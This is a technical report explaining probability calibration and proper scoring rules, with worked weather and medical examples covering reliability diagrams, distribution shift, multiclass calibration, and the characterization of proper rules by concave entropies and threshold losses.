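# Proper scoring rules and the assessment of calibration from finite samples

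## What it means for forecasts to be calibrated

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% chance that a borrower will default. Weather services publish such forecasts daily, doctors and insurers apply them to individual people, and most machine-learning classifiers produce them. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) traces research on calibration back to at least the early 1900s, when meteorologists suggested expressing predictions as probabilities and comparing them with observed frequencies. Other fields have since studied it under names such as reliability, realism and external validity.

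People who assess forecasters mostly rely on two tools. A scoring rule penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known, and under a *proper* scoring rule forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probabilities they believe. A calibration check compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Both tools use a finite record, which may hold a few dozen forecasts or a million. Calibration is a property of the process that jointly generates forecasts and outcomes, and most of the difficulties in the subject come from having to infer it from a sample.

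### Forecasts, outcomes and the calibration function

Suppose a forecaster states a probability of rain, s, every morning, and let y = 1 if it rains that day and y = 0 if it stays dry. The joint distribution of s and y gives the share of days on which each combination of forecast and outcome occurs. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a forecaster by two functions taken from this distribution, which give how often the forecaster uses each value of s and how often it rains on the days with that value. The table below shows both functions for an invented forecaster who uses only four values.

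| Forecast s | Share of all days | Days with this forecast and rain | Days with this forecast and no rain | Frequency of rain given the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 6% | 24% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 18% | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% | 6% | 70% |

The third column adds up to 44%. This is the base rate, the overall frequency of rain when one ignores the forecasts. The last column is the calibration function,

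eta(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s),

which is the true frequency of the event among all cases with forecast s. At a forecast of 90%, for instance, it equals 14/20, or 70%. A forecaster is calibrated if eta(s) = s for every forecast value that occurs. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, note that this one function holds all the information there is about a forecaster's calibration. The forecaster in the table meets the condition at 40% and fails it at the other three values.

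Calibration conditions on the forecast, and it is easy to condition on the outcome by mistake. If a forecaster says 55% before every rainy day and 45% before every dry one, anyone who knows this habit can predict the weather perfectly, but the calibration is very poor because eta(0.55) is 1 and eta(0.45) is 0. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper about evaluating forecasts of extreme events, distinguishes calibration, which concerns the distribution of the outcome given the forecast, from sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictions are and depends on the forecasts alone.

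*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes the definition in another way. Suppose the forecasts stay the same, but each day's real weather is replaced by the toss of a coin that lands on "rain" with the forecast probability. For a calibrated forecaster, the joint distribution of forecasts and simulated outcomes is identical to the real one, so nobody who sees only forecasts and outcomes could tell whether the outcomes were real or simulated.

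Calibrated forecasts are therefore convenient to act on. Gopalan and Hu consider someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the probability of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so carrying it is the better choice whenever p is at least 10%. Someone whose only information is a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold to the forecast directly. With the forecaster in the table, they would first have to work out that a forecast of 10% means a 20% chance of rain.

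### Why one forecast settles nothing

Nobody can observe eta(s), the last column of the table. A record gives only the observed frequency, which is the number of rainy days with forecast s divided by the number of days with forecast s. DeGroot and Fienberg list three readings of eta(s): a theoretical value for an infinite run of days, the actual relative frequency in a finite run, or the personal probability of an observer comparing forecasters. Here eta(s) always means the theoretical value, and the observed frequency is an estimate of it.

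The observed frequency can differ substantially from eta when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster has eta(0.7) = 0.7 and issues a 70% forecast on ten independent days. The chance of exactly seven rainy days is only 27%, and the chance of five or fewer is 15%. If the chance of rain on those days were actually 50%, seven out of ten would still be rainy 12% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of calibration. With 1,000 such days, the observed frequency is typically within a point or two of eta(0.7). *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers sometimes define calibration by the underlying probabilities and sometimes by the outcomes, and that the two definitions agree, up to small sampling errors, when the groups are large and the outcomes sufficiently independent.

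The smallest record has a single entry. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain for one particular day. Whether or not it rains, nobody can tell from that day if 0.7 was the underlying probability, because the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and a 70% forecast allows both. One day can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. But if the meteorologist forecasts 0.7 on D days, one can check whether it rained on about 0.7D of them.

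Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, counts it as an advantage of calibration that we can assess it without deciding whether a given day had a true probability of rain, or whether the forecast matched it. To define that probability as a frequency, we would have to collect all the days that were identical to the given day in every relevant respect. Dawid doubts both that such a selection makes practical sense and that different forecasters would agree on it. To assess calibration, we only need to collect the days with the same forecast, which anybody can pick out.

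*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that outcomes reveal little about the probability of rain on a single day. In one world, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In another, half of the days, chosen at random in advance, have probability 1 of rain and the rest have probability 0. The two worlds produce the same data, and a forecaster who says 50% each day is calibrated in both. Data can still show that a constant 1/2 was not the best available description, but only if someone else's forecasts turn out more accurate on new days.

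### Different forecasts for the same day

Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about tomorrow because calibration averages over all the days with the same forecast. Gopalan and Hu mention in a footnote that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain at 60% where another puts it at 30%. This could happen, for example, in an imaginary climate where air pressure is either low or high, the wind blows from either the west or the east, and all four combinations are equally common.

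| Kind of day | Frequency of rain | Forecast from pressure | Forecast from wind | Base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, west wind | 90% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Low pressure, east wind | 50% | 70% | 30% | 45% |
| High pressure, west wind | 30% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| High pressure, east wind | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% |

Two forecasters can both be calibrated and still give different probabilities of rain for the same day. In one town, it rains on 90% of low-pressure days with a west wind and 50% of those with an east wind, which averages to 70%. High-pressure days average 20%. A forecaster who looks only at the barometer, and says 70% when pressure is low and 20% when it is high, is calibrated. Averaged over pressure instead, the frequency of rain is 60% for west winds and 30% for east winds, so a forecaster who looks only at the weather vane and gives those numbers is calibrated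 too. On a low-pressure day with an east wind, the first forecaster says 70% and the second says 30%, although it rains on 50% of such days. Both are calibrated because the 70% is an average over all low-pressure days and the 30% is an average over all days with an east wind.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a forecaster is calibrated if it sorts cases into groups, by any rule, and forecasts for each case the true frequency of the event in its group. Groups with the same frequency get the same forecast, and pooling them leaves the frequency unchanged, so the event happens in a fraction s of all the cases with forecast s. The finest sorting gives every distinguishable kind of case its own group, which makes the forecasts the best possible given the available information, while the coarsest puts all cases in one group, so the forecaster always states the base rate.

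The base-rate forecaster in the last column of the table says 45% every day, and it rains on 45% of all days. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg call such forecasts "clearly useless" once one knows the base rate. Two other papers give similar examples. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) describe a model that assigns "dog" a probability of 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart suppose that it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day.

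Calibration does not measure resolution, which is how far the event's frequency varies between groups of cases with different forecasts. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. He adds that this alone doesn't make their forecasts good, since a forecaster who always gave the long-term frequency of rain would also be well calibrated.

DeGroot and Fienberg point out that the average of two calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated. In the invented climate, the average of the barometer and vane forecasts is 65% on low-pressure days with a west wind, but it rains on 90% of those days.

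Roth and colleagues propose a procedure for reconciling two such forecasters when, for example, one says 70% and the other 30% for the same day. The first step is to collect the cases on which the two disagree substantially and in the same direction, and measure how often the event happened among them. The two forecasters' average probabilities for that group differ, so the observed frequency must differ from at least one of them. In the example, the group is the low-pressure days with an east wind. The event happened on 50% of those days, so both forecasters are off by 20 percentage points. Correcting a forecaster on the group lowers that forecaster's expected squared error, and repeating the steps brings the two into agreement on almost all cases. Roth and colleagues don't promise that the resulting forecasts will be right, because the process stops when the available models agree, which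 may happen well before either has reached the right answer.

### Calibrated overall and wrong in every group

The forecaster in the climate example is right on average but wrong about every kind of day. The same can happen with medical forecasts. Suppose a clinic tells each of 1,000 patients that they have a 50% risk of some illness. Half of them belong to a group in which 30% fall ill, and the other half to a group in which 70% do. Then 150 + 350 = 500 patients fall ill, so eta(0.5) is 0.5 and the clinic's forecasts are calibrated. Yet they are 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 20 too low for the second. The spread of true frequencies behind a single forecast value is called grouping loss, and it reappears in the analysis of average scores.

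Miscalibration in a small group is even easier to miss. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a rare medical history. Suppose that, among patients with a 10% forecast, 5% have that history and develop the disease with a frequency of 48%, while the others develop it with a frequency of 8%. The overall frequency is 0.05 × 48% + 0.95 × 8% = 10%, which matches the forecast, but the frequency among patients with the rare history is nearly five times the forecast.

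Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worry that a lender could discriminate, through malice or laziness, by giving every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The lender's forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on that community, but it would turn down the members who would have repaid. Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within each of a large, specified collection of groups, including overlapping ones.

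Forecasts cannot be expected to be calibrated within every group. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) observes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all groups, because for any other predictor one can define a group that consists of its errors. For example, the dry days among those with a 70% forecast form a group in which it never rains, so the forecasts are not calibrated within it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this and require calibration only within groups that one could have picked out beforehand from the available data. In their example, one city has a forecast of 80% rain for each of ten winter days and another has a forecast of 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city complains that the forecasts for her sunny days were unfairly gloomy, since those days were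 just as sunny as the other city's. But nobody could have told her sunny days from her rainy ones in advance, so it is unreasonable to expect the forecasts to be accurate for the sunny days alone.

The restriction deals with the technical objection, but Hu mainly objects to a claim that writers on algorithmic fairness often make, that if a risk score is calibrated within each race, a given score "means the same thing" for a person of any race. Hu replies that a person also has an age, a sex, a postcode and a medical history, and the score may be badly calibrated within groups defined by those. Calibration within each race doesn't show that race is the grouping that determines what the score means for this person. One case belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and it isn't clear which frequency to use. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn and Hans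 Reichenbach.

The problem has practical consequences in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews well-documented examples of valid methods that give the same person very different risks, and concludes that people don't have a unique true risk. Dawid takes a similar view in *On Individual Risk* (2014). He finds some fault with every account of individual risk, but grants that one can test forecasts in aggregate against outcomes.

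*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that different prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, and that one can simply choose a method expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest. This seems right for an insurer, who cares about the average over a portfolio. It is less helpful when people disagree about which sets should be of interest, as in the dispute Hu describes.

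### The true calibration error and the reliability diagram

Real forecasters are never exactly calibrated, so it is useful to say how far off they are. The true calibration error is the average distance between the forecast and the calibration function,

true calibration error = E |s − eta(s)|,

where the average runs over the whole distribution of forecasts, so that common forecast values count for more. For the four-value forecaster in the first table it is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. The absolute value matters. This forecaster's average forecast is 47% and the base rate is 44%, a difference of only three points, because forecasts that are too low on some days make up for forecasts that are too high on others.

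Terminology varies between papers. Gopalan and Hu use "expected calibration error", or ECE, for the true quantity, while much of the machine-learning literature uses it for an estimate made by grouping similar forecasts into bins. This report calls that estimate "binned calibration error". Kumar and colleagues define calibration error as the square root of the average squared distance, which raises the error in the example from nine points to eleven. Two published calibration errors may therefore differ only because they were computed with different formulas.

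Gopalan and Hu ask that a good measure not change sharply when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, but the true calibration error can. The clinic that tells all its patients 50% has a true calibration error of zero. Suppose it now says 50.001% to the group with frequency 70% and 49.999% to the group with frequency 30%. The two groups no longer share a forecast, so eta(0.50001) is 0.7, eta(0.49999) is 0.3, and the true calibration error jumps to about 0.2.

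The error also can't be observed directly, because it depends on eta. Kumar and colleagues stress that when forecasts can take any value in a continuous range, nobody can estimate eta from data without assuming that it is smooth, which can't be verified in practice. The usual workaround is to group the forecasts into bins, but this has its own problems.

A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, shows detail that a single number loses. It groups the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, and plots the observed frequency of the event in each bin on the vertical axis against the average forecast on the horizontal axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, apart from chance scatter. Points above the diagonal show forecasts that were too low, and points below it show forecasts that were too high. The four-value forecaster would have points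 at (10%, 20%), (40%, 40%), (70%, 60%) and (90%, 70%), which form a line flatter than the diagonal that starts above it and ends below. This pattern is typical of overconfidence, where forecasts are closer to 0 and 100% than the frequencies justify. The base-rate forecaster has a single point, on the diagonal.

The points on a reliability diagram can represent very different numbers of cases. Gupta and Ramdas drew one for an image classifier on a standard test set, using its confidence in the label it chose, and found nearly 92% of the cases in the top bin, from 90% to 100%. All the other points, which take up most of the diagram, were based on the remaining 8%.

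### A different population

Calibration in one population implies nothing about calibration in another, because eta(s) is a frequency in a particular joint distribution and can change when that distribution changes, even if the forecaster's method stays the same. Suppose the clinic that forecasts 50% for every patient opens a branch where all the patients come from the 70% group. Its forecasts were perfectly calibrated for its original patients, but they are 20 points too low for patients at the branch.

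In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the frequency of the outcome within each kind of case stays the same. Suppose that in the invented climate the wind starts to blow from the west on 80% of days, at both high and low pressure, while the frequency of rain for each kind of day stays the same. It now rains on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of low-pressure days, so the barometer forecaster, who still says 70%, is no longer calibrated. A forecaster who used both pressure and wind direction, and forecast the frequency of rain for each of the four kinds of day, would remain calibrated, even though wind direction was not needed for calibration before the shift.

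Label shift is another kind of change, in which the base rate moves but the distribution of cases within each outcome stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a paper on fast classifiers, gives the example of a content filter built when 20% of items were unsafe. Six months later, a wave of adversarial material has raised the share to 35%. The correct odds are now the old odds multiplied by (0.35/0.65) / (0.20/0.80), or about 2.15. A forecast of 20% should now be 35%, and one of 50% should be 68%. The points on the reliability diagram all rise above the diagonal.

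The correction is easy if we know the new base rate and know that the change is a pure label shift, but in practice we often know neither. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, treats different kinds of shift as separate hypotheses to test, and does not infer one kind merely because a correction for another has failed.

A model that is calibrated on one dataset can be poorly calibrated on another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study of models for chronic kidney disease, reports a calibration error of 0.000 after recalibration on data in which 62.5% of patients had the disease. The models were no longer calibrated in a population where 23.7% had it. This was a deliberate stress test in which the second dataset also lacked seven of the models' 24 input features, so one can't tell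 how much of the miscalibration came from the change in prevalence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with one fitted number, on models that classify satellite images. When the scaling was fitted on clean images, one model's calibration error on heavily clouded images was 0.403, compared with 0.400 without scaling.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up, but also work in which larger models and larger training sets tended to improve calibration on unfamiliar data. Calibration therefore needs to be measured again in each new population.

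### More than two outcomes

A classifier may assign probabilities to more than two outcomes, such as ten kinds of object or a hundred diagnoses. Its forecast is then a vector of probabilities that add up to 1, and "calibrated" can mean at least three things.

- Full-vector calibration, also known as canonical calibration: among all the cases with the same vector of forecasts, each class occurs as often as the vector states.
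- Class-wise calibration: for each class separately, among all the cases where that class has forecast s, it occurs a fraction s of the time, whatever the forecasts for the other classes.
- Top-prediction calibration, or confidence calibration: among all the cases where the most likely class has forecast s, the classifier's choice is right a fraction s of the time.

Full-vector calibration implies the other two kinds, but neither of them implies full-vector calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show the second point with a three-class classifier that predicts each of six probability vectors equally often.

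| Class 1: forecast | Class 1: true frequency | Class 2: forecast | Class 2: true frequency | Class 3: forecast | Class 3: true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

None of the six forecast vectors matches the true class frequencies, but the forecasts are correct on average. The top forecast is always 60%, and the true frequencies of the chosen class (60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50%) average 60%. For each class, the true frequencies also average to the forecast value across the rows that share that value. For example, class 1 has a forecast of 10% in two rows, and its true frequencies there are 20% and 0%, which average 10%.

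With two outcomes, full-vector and class-wise calibration are equivalent. Top-prediction calibration is weaker even in this case, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues include it in the equivalence. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70% on half the days and 30% on the other half, and it rains on 80% of the days in the first group and 40% of those in the second. The favoured outcome has a forecast probability of 70% every day. It occurs on 80% of the days when rain is favoured and 60% of the days when dry weather is favoured, so on 70% of days overall. Top-prediction calibration therefore holds, although both forecasts of rain are 10 percentage points too low.

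The weaker conditions leave out information that can matter. One image classifier might give 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "person", and another 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "animal". A check of the top prediction treats the two alike, though a self-driving car may need to react differently to a possible person than to a possible animal. Gupta and Ramdas describe a model with top-prediction calibration that tells a patient she most likely has disease D, with probability 0.6. Calibration here guarantees only that the model is right 60% of the time across all patients whose top prediction has probability 0.6, whichever disease it names. In their example the model is right 20% of the time when it names one disease and 100% of the time when it names the other, which averages to 60%, so the 0.6 is badly wrong for every one of these patients.

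They propose to condition on the named class as well as its probability, and call this top-label calibration (a term that Kumar and colleagues use for the ordinary top-prediction version). In the bin from 50% to 60%, the image classifier from the reliability diagram had an average confidence of 54.5% and about the same accuracy, but it was right about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% of the time when it chose another. Across four network designs, calibration error was often two to three times as large when it took the named class into account.

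Full-vector calibration would rule out all of these failures, but it needs a lot of data because hardly any two cases share the same forecast vector. Gupta and Ramdas call it infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) likewise describes full-vector errors as notoriously difficult to estimate, and top-prediction calibration as the weakest of the three notions. Top-prediction calibration is also the one most often reported, so a statement that a classifier "is calibrated" usually concerns only its top prediction.

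## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyze the weather. A forecaster may then resort to "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what he expects. Brier wanted a scoring scheme that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He doubted that one existed for forecasts in general, but thought he had found one for probability forecasts.

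Brier proposed averaging the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is exactly twice the squared error (s − y)². He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The average squared error was just under 0.10. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22, and 0% every time 0.30. Brier concluded that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

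### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let p be the forecaster's own probability of rain and s the probability they state. Write A(s) for the penalty if it rains and B(s) for the penalty if it stays dry. The forecaster then expects a penalty of

R(s, p) = p A(s) + (1 − p) B(s).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than s = p. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. A rule that assigns every forecast the same penalty is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

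For squared error, A(s) = (1 − s)² and B(s) = s², and multiplying out gives

R(s, p) = p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when s = p, and the forecaster cannot control the last term, so squared error is strictly proper.

For cross-entropy, the expected penalty is −p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope as s increases is

−p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / (s(1 − s)),

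which is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above it. The expected penalty falls until s reaches p and rises from there, so cross-entropy is strictly proper as well. If p is exactly 0 or 1, only one of the two logarithms remains, and it is zero for the honest forecast and positive for all others.

Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits I. J. Good with a proof for the logarithmic rule soon afterwards. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, name John McCarthy as the first to state the general property clearly, in 1956. They add that multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, never changes which forecast is best. Some papers reverse the sign and treat scores as rewards to maximize.

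### Rules that reward dishonest forecasts

Absolute error, |s − y|, grows with the distance between forecast and outcome, but it does not reward honest probabilities. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%.

| Stated forecast | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
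| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The first two rules are lowest at 70%, but absolute error keeps falling until 100%. In general, its expected value is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + (1 − 2p)s. This is linear in s, so it is lowest at one end. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) note in *Properization* that the best report is 1 for beliefs above one half and 0 for beliefs below it. A weather service that graded its staff this way would receive only forecasts of 0 and 100%, and its readers could not tell a 55% chance of rain from a 95% chance.

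Adjusting a proper rule can also make it improper. Suppose a city worries about floods and triples the squared error on rainy days. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports a probability s now has an expected penalty of 3 × 0.7 × (1 − s)² + 0.3 × s², which is smallest when s is 2.1/2.4, or 87.5%. Brehmer and Gneiting describe the same effect in forecasts of continuous quantities, where weighting a proper rule by the outcome makes it improper unless the weight is constant.

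Skill scores raise a similar problem. They divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the base rate, by the improvement that perfect forecasts would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For squared error, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

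Brehmer and Gneiting describe a way to make improper scoring rules proper. The scorer works out which report would be best for someone who believed the stated forecast, and scores that report instead, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Applied to absolute error, this method turns a forecast of 70% into 100% before scoring it. The resulting rule is the zero-one error, which gives a penalty of 1 if the forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Its average is the ordinary error rate of a classifier. The zero-one error is proper, contrary to what some statisticians have written, but it is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects the same penalty of 0.3 for any forecast above 50%.

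### Every proper rule comes from a concave curve

Let H(p) = R(p, p) be the expected penalty of a forecaster who honestly reports belief p. Under a proper rule, this is the lowest expected penalty a forecaster with that belief can achieve, and it is called the entropy of the rule. For squared error it is p(1 − p). For cross-entropy it is −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy. Both are zero when the outcome is certain and highest at p = 1/2.

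The divergence is the extra penalty that a forecaster with belief p expects from stating s:

d(s, p) = R(s, p) − H(p).

If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is p but states s, the expected extra penalty is (s − p)² for squared error. For cross-entropy it is p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same formulas give the average extra penalty for an honest mistake, with p as the true frequency of rain and s as the forecaster's mistaken belief. By the table, saying 90% when the probability is 70% adds 0.04 to the expected squared error and 0.154 to the expected cross-entropy. Saying 70% when the probability is 90% adds the same 0.04 to squared error but 0.116 to cross-entropy. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result of Leonard Savage that, for yes-or-no events, a symmetric divergence can come from a proper rule only if it is a multiple of (s − p)².

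The entropy determines the rule, as can be seen on a graph of expected penalty against the belief p. Each forecast s appears as a straight line, because R(s, p) = p A(s) + (1 − p) B(s) is linear in p. The line runs from height B(s) at p = 0, where rain is impossible, to height A(s) at p = 1, where rain is certain. A forecaster with belief p wants the line that is lowest at p. If the rule is proper, that is the line for s = p, and its height there is H(p). The curve H therefore runs along the underside of all the lines, so it is concave, or dome-shaped. Each line touches the curve at its own forecast and never passes below it, so it is a tangent.

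The argument also works in reverse. Take any concave curve H, draw its tangent at s, and read off the heights at the two ends:

A(s) = H(s) + (1 − s)H′(s) and B(s) = H(s) − sH′(s),

where H′ is the slope. These two penalties form a proper scoring rule, because a tangent to a dome lies on or above the dome everywhere. Someone with belief p who states s pays the height of the wrong tangent at p, and the gap between that tangent and the dome is the divergence. If the dome has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper.

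For example, H(s) = s(1 − s) has slope 1 − 2s, and the formulas give A(s) = (1 − s)² and B(s) = s², which is squared error. The Shannon entropy has slope ln((1 − s)/s), which gives A(s) = −ln(s) and B(s) = −ln(1 − s).

A scoring rule can give honest forecasts a concave expected penalty and still not be proper. Under absolute error, a forecaster who honestly reports a belief p expects a penalty of 2p(1 − p), which is concave and the same as under Brier's original score. But the expected penalty for forecasting 70%, plotted against the forecaster's belief, is a straight line that crosses this curve instead of being tangent to it, and lies below it for beliefs between 50% and 70%. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.46 for reporting 70%.

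According to Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, McCarthy stated this characterization, and Hendrickson and Buehler proved it in 1971. Savage published his version that same year, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the theorem to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity. They work with rewards rather than penalties, so their curves are convex. With three possible outcomes, the curve becomes a dome over a triangle and the tangent lines become planes, but the argument is the same. Infinite penalties, such as the one cross-entropy imposes on a forecast of 0% when it rains, need more care because the tangent at the edge is vertical. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, covers this case for any finite number of outcomes.

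### Proper rules as averages over decisions

Scoring rules also have a practical interpretation, which starts from the umbrella decision described earlier. The threshold for carrying an umbrella was a 10% chance of rain there, but other people have other costs. Someone with threshold t loses t by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 1 − t by getting wet. If they rely on the forecast s, their loss is

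L_t(s, y) = y(1 − t) if s is below t, and (1 − y)t if s is above t.

This loss is a proper scoring rule. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)t from carrying the umbrella and p(1 − t) from leaving it at home, so carrying it is better exactly when p is above t. An honest forecast therefore always leads to the better choice. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, point out that almost any decision problem yields a proper rule if we assume that people choose the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and score the forecaster by the loss that results.

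In 1989 Mark Schervish proved a converse for yes-or-no events. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper rule is a weighted sum of these simple losses, apart from an amount that depends only on the outcome. When the weights vary smoothly, one can write the penalty as

∫ w(t) L_t(s, y) dt, with t running from 0 to 1 and w(t) never negative.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights as w(t) = 2 for squared error and 1/(t(1 − t)) for cross-entropy. To check the first, suppose the forecast is 70% and it rains. People with thresholds below 70% took their umbrellas and lost nothing, while those with higher thresholds got wet and lost 1 − t each. Integrating 2(1 − t) from t = 0.7 to t = 1 gives 0.09, which is the squared error, (1 − 0.7)².

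The entropy of L_t is the smaller of p(1 − t) and (1 − p)t, whose graph is a tent with its peak at p = t. A weighted sum of many tents with different peaks forms a dome that bends most sharply where the tents have the most weight, so w(t) = −H″(t), where H″ is the second derivative of H. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of Schervish's theorem and relates it to the description by divergences.

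For a decision-maker, w(t) represents how much decisions with threshold t matter. These decisions may belong to many people who use the same forecast, or to one person who doesn't yet know which decision they will face. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein takes the second view. He argues that if people value a probability by the losses they expect from acting on it, averaged over the decisions they might face, their measure of inaccuracy is a proper scoring rule.

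The weights can determine which of two forecasters is better. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A dry-day specialist identifies one day in five that is certain to stay dry, and says 0% on those days and 62.5% on all others. A wet-day specialist identifies a different one day in five that is certain to be rainy, and says 100% on those days and 37.5% on all others. Both are calibrated, and both have an average squared error of 0.1875. But a person with a threshold of 10% loses an average of 0.03 a day with the dry-day specialist and 0.05 with the wet-day specialist, whose forecasts never fall below 10%, so the person always carries an umbrella. For a person with a threshold of 90%, the two losses are reversed.

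Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. Propriety guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The city that worries about floods should therefore choose a rule that gives more weight to low thresholds, which people use when deciding whether to take cheap precautions against an unlikely disaster. Unlike tripling the penalty on rainy days, this keeps the rule proper. A public weather service can hardly know the costs of everyone who uses its forecasts, so its choice of weights will always depend partly on judgement.

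A rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. If nobody had a threshold between 40% and 60%, a forecaster who believed 50% could say 45% or 55% without making anyone worse off. The zero-one error is the extreme case, with all its weight at a threshold of 50%.

Plaud and colleagues used the formula to test language models whose probabilities are hidden. For a yes-or-no question, they add a chosen amount to the model's internal score for "yes" and see which answer it gives. This reveals whether the hidden probability is above a threshold t, which is all one needs to compute L_t. They draw a new random threshold for each question, ask once, and weight the loss by w(t). The average is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected score, obtained without seeing any of the probabilities, but the method adds random error. For squared error with uniformly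 drawn thresholds, it adds at most 1/3 to the variance per question, but for cross-entropy it can add far more if the model is often confident and wrong.

### A worse forecast often scores better

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty, but a worse forecast can easily score better on a single day. Suppose that the chance of rain is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01 if it rains, and 0.49 and 0.81 if it stays dry. The 90% forecast therefore scores better 70% of the time. Its average penalty is still higher, 0.25 against 0.21, because the extra penalty on dry days is much larger than the saving on rainy ones.

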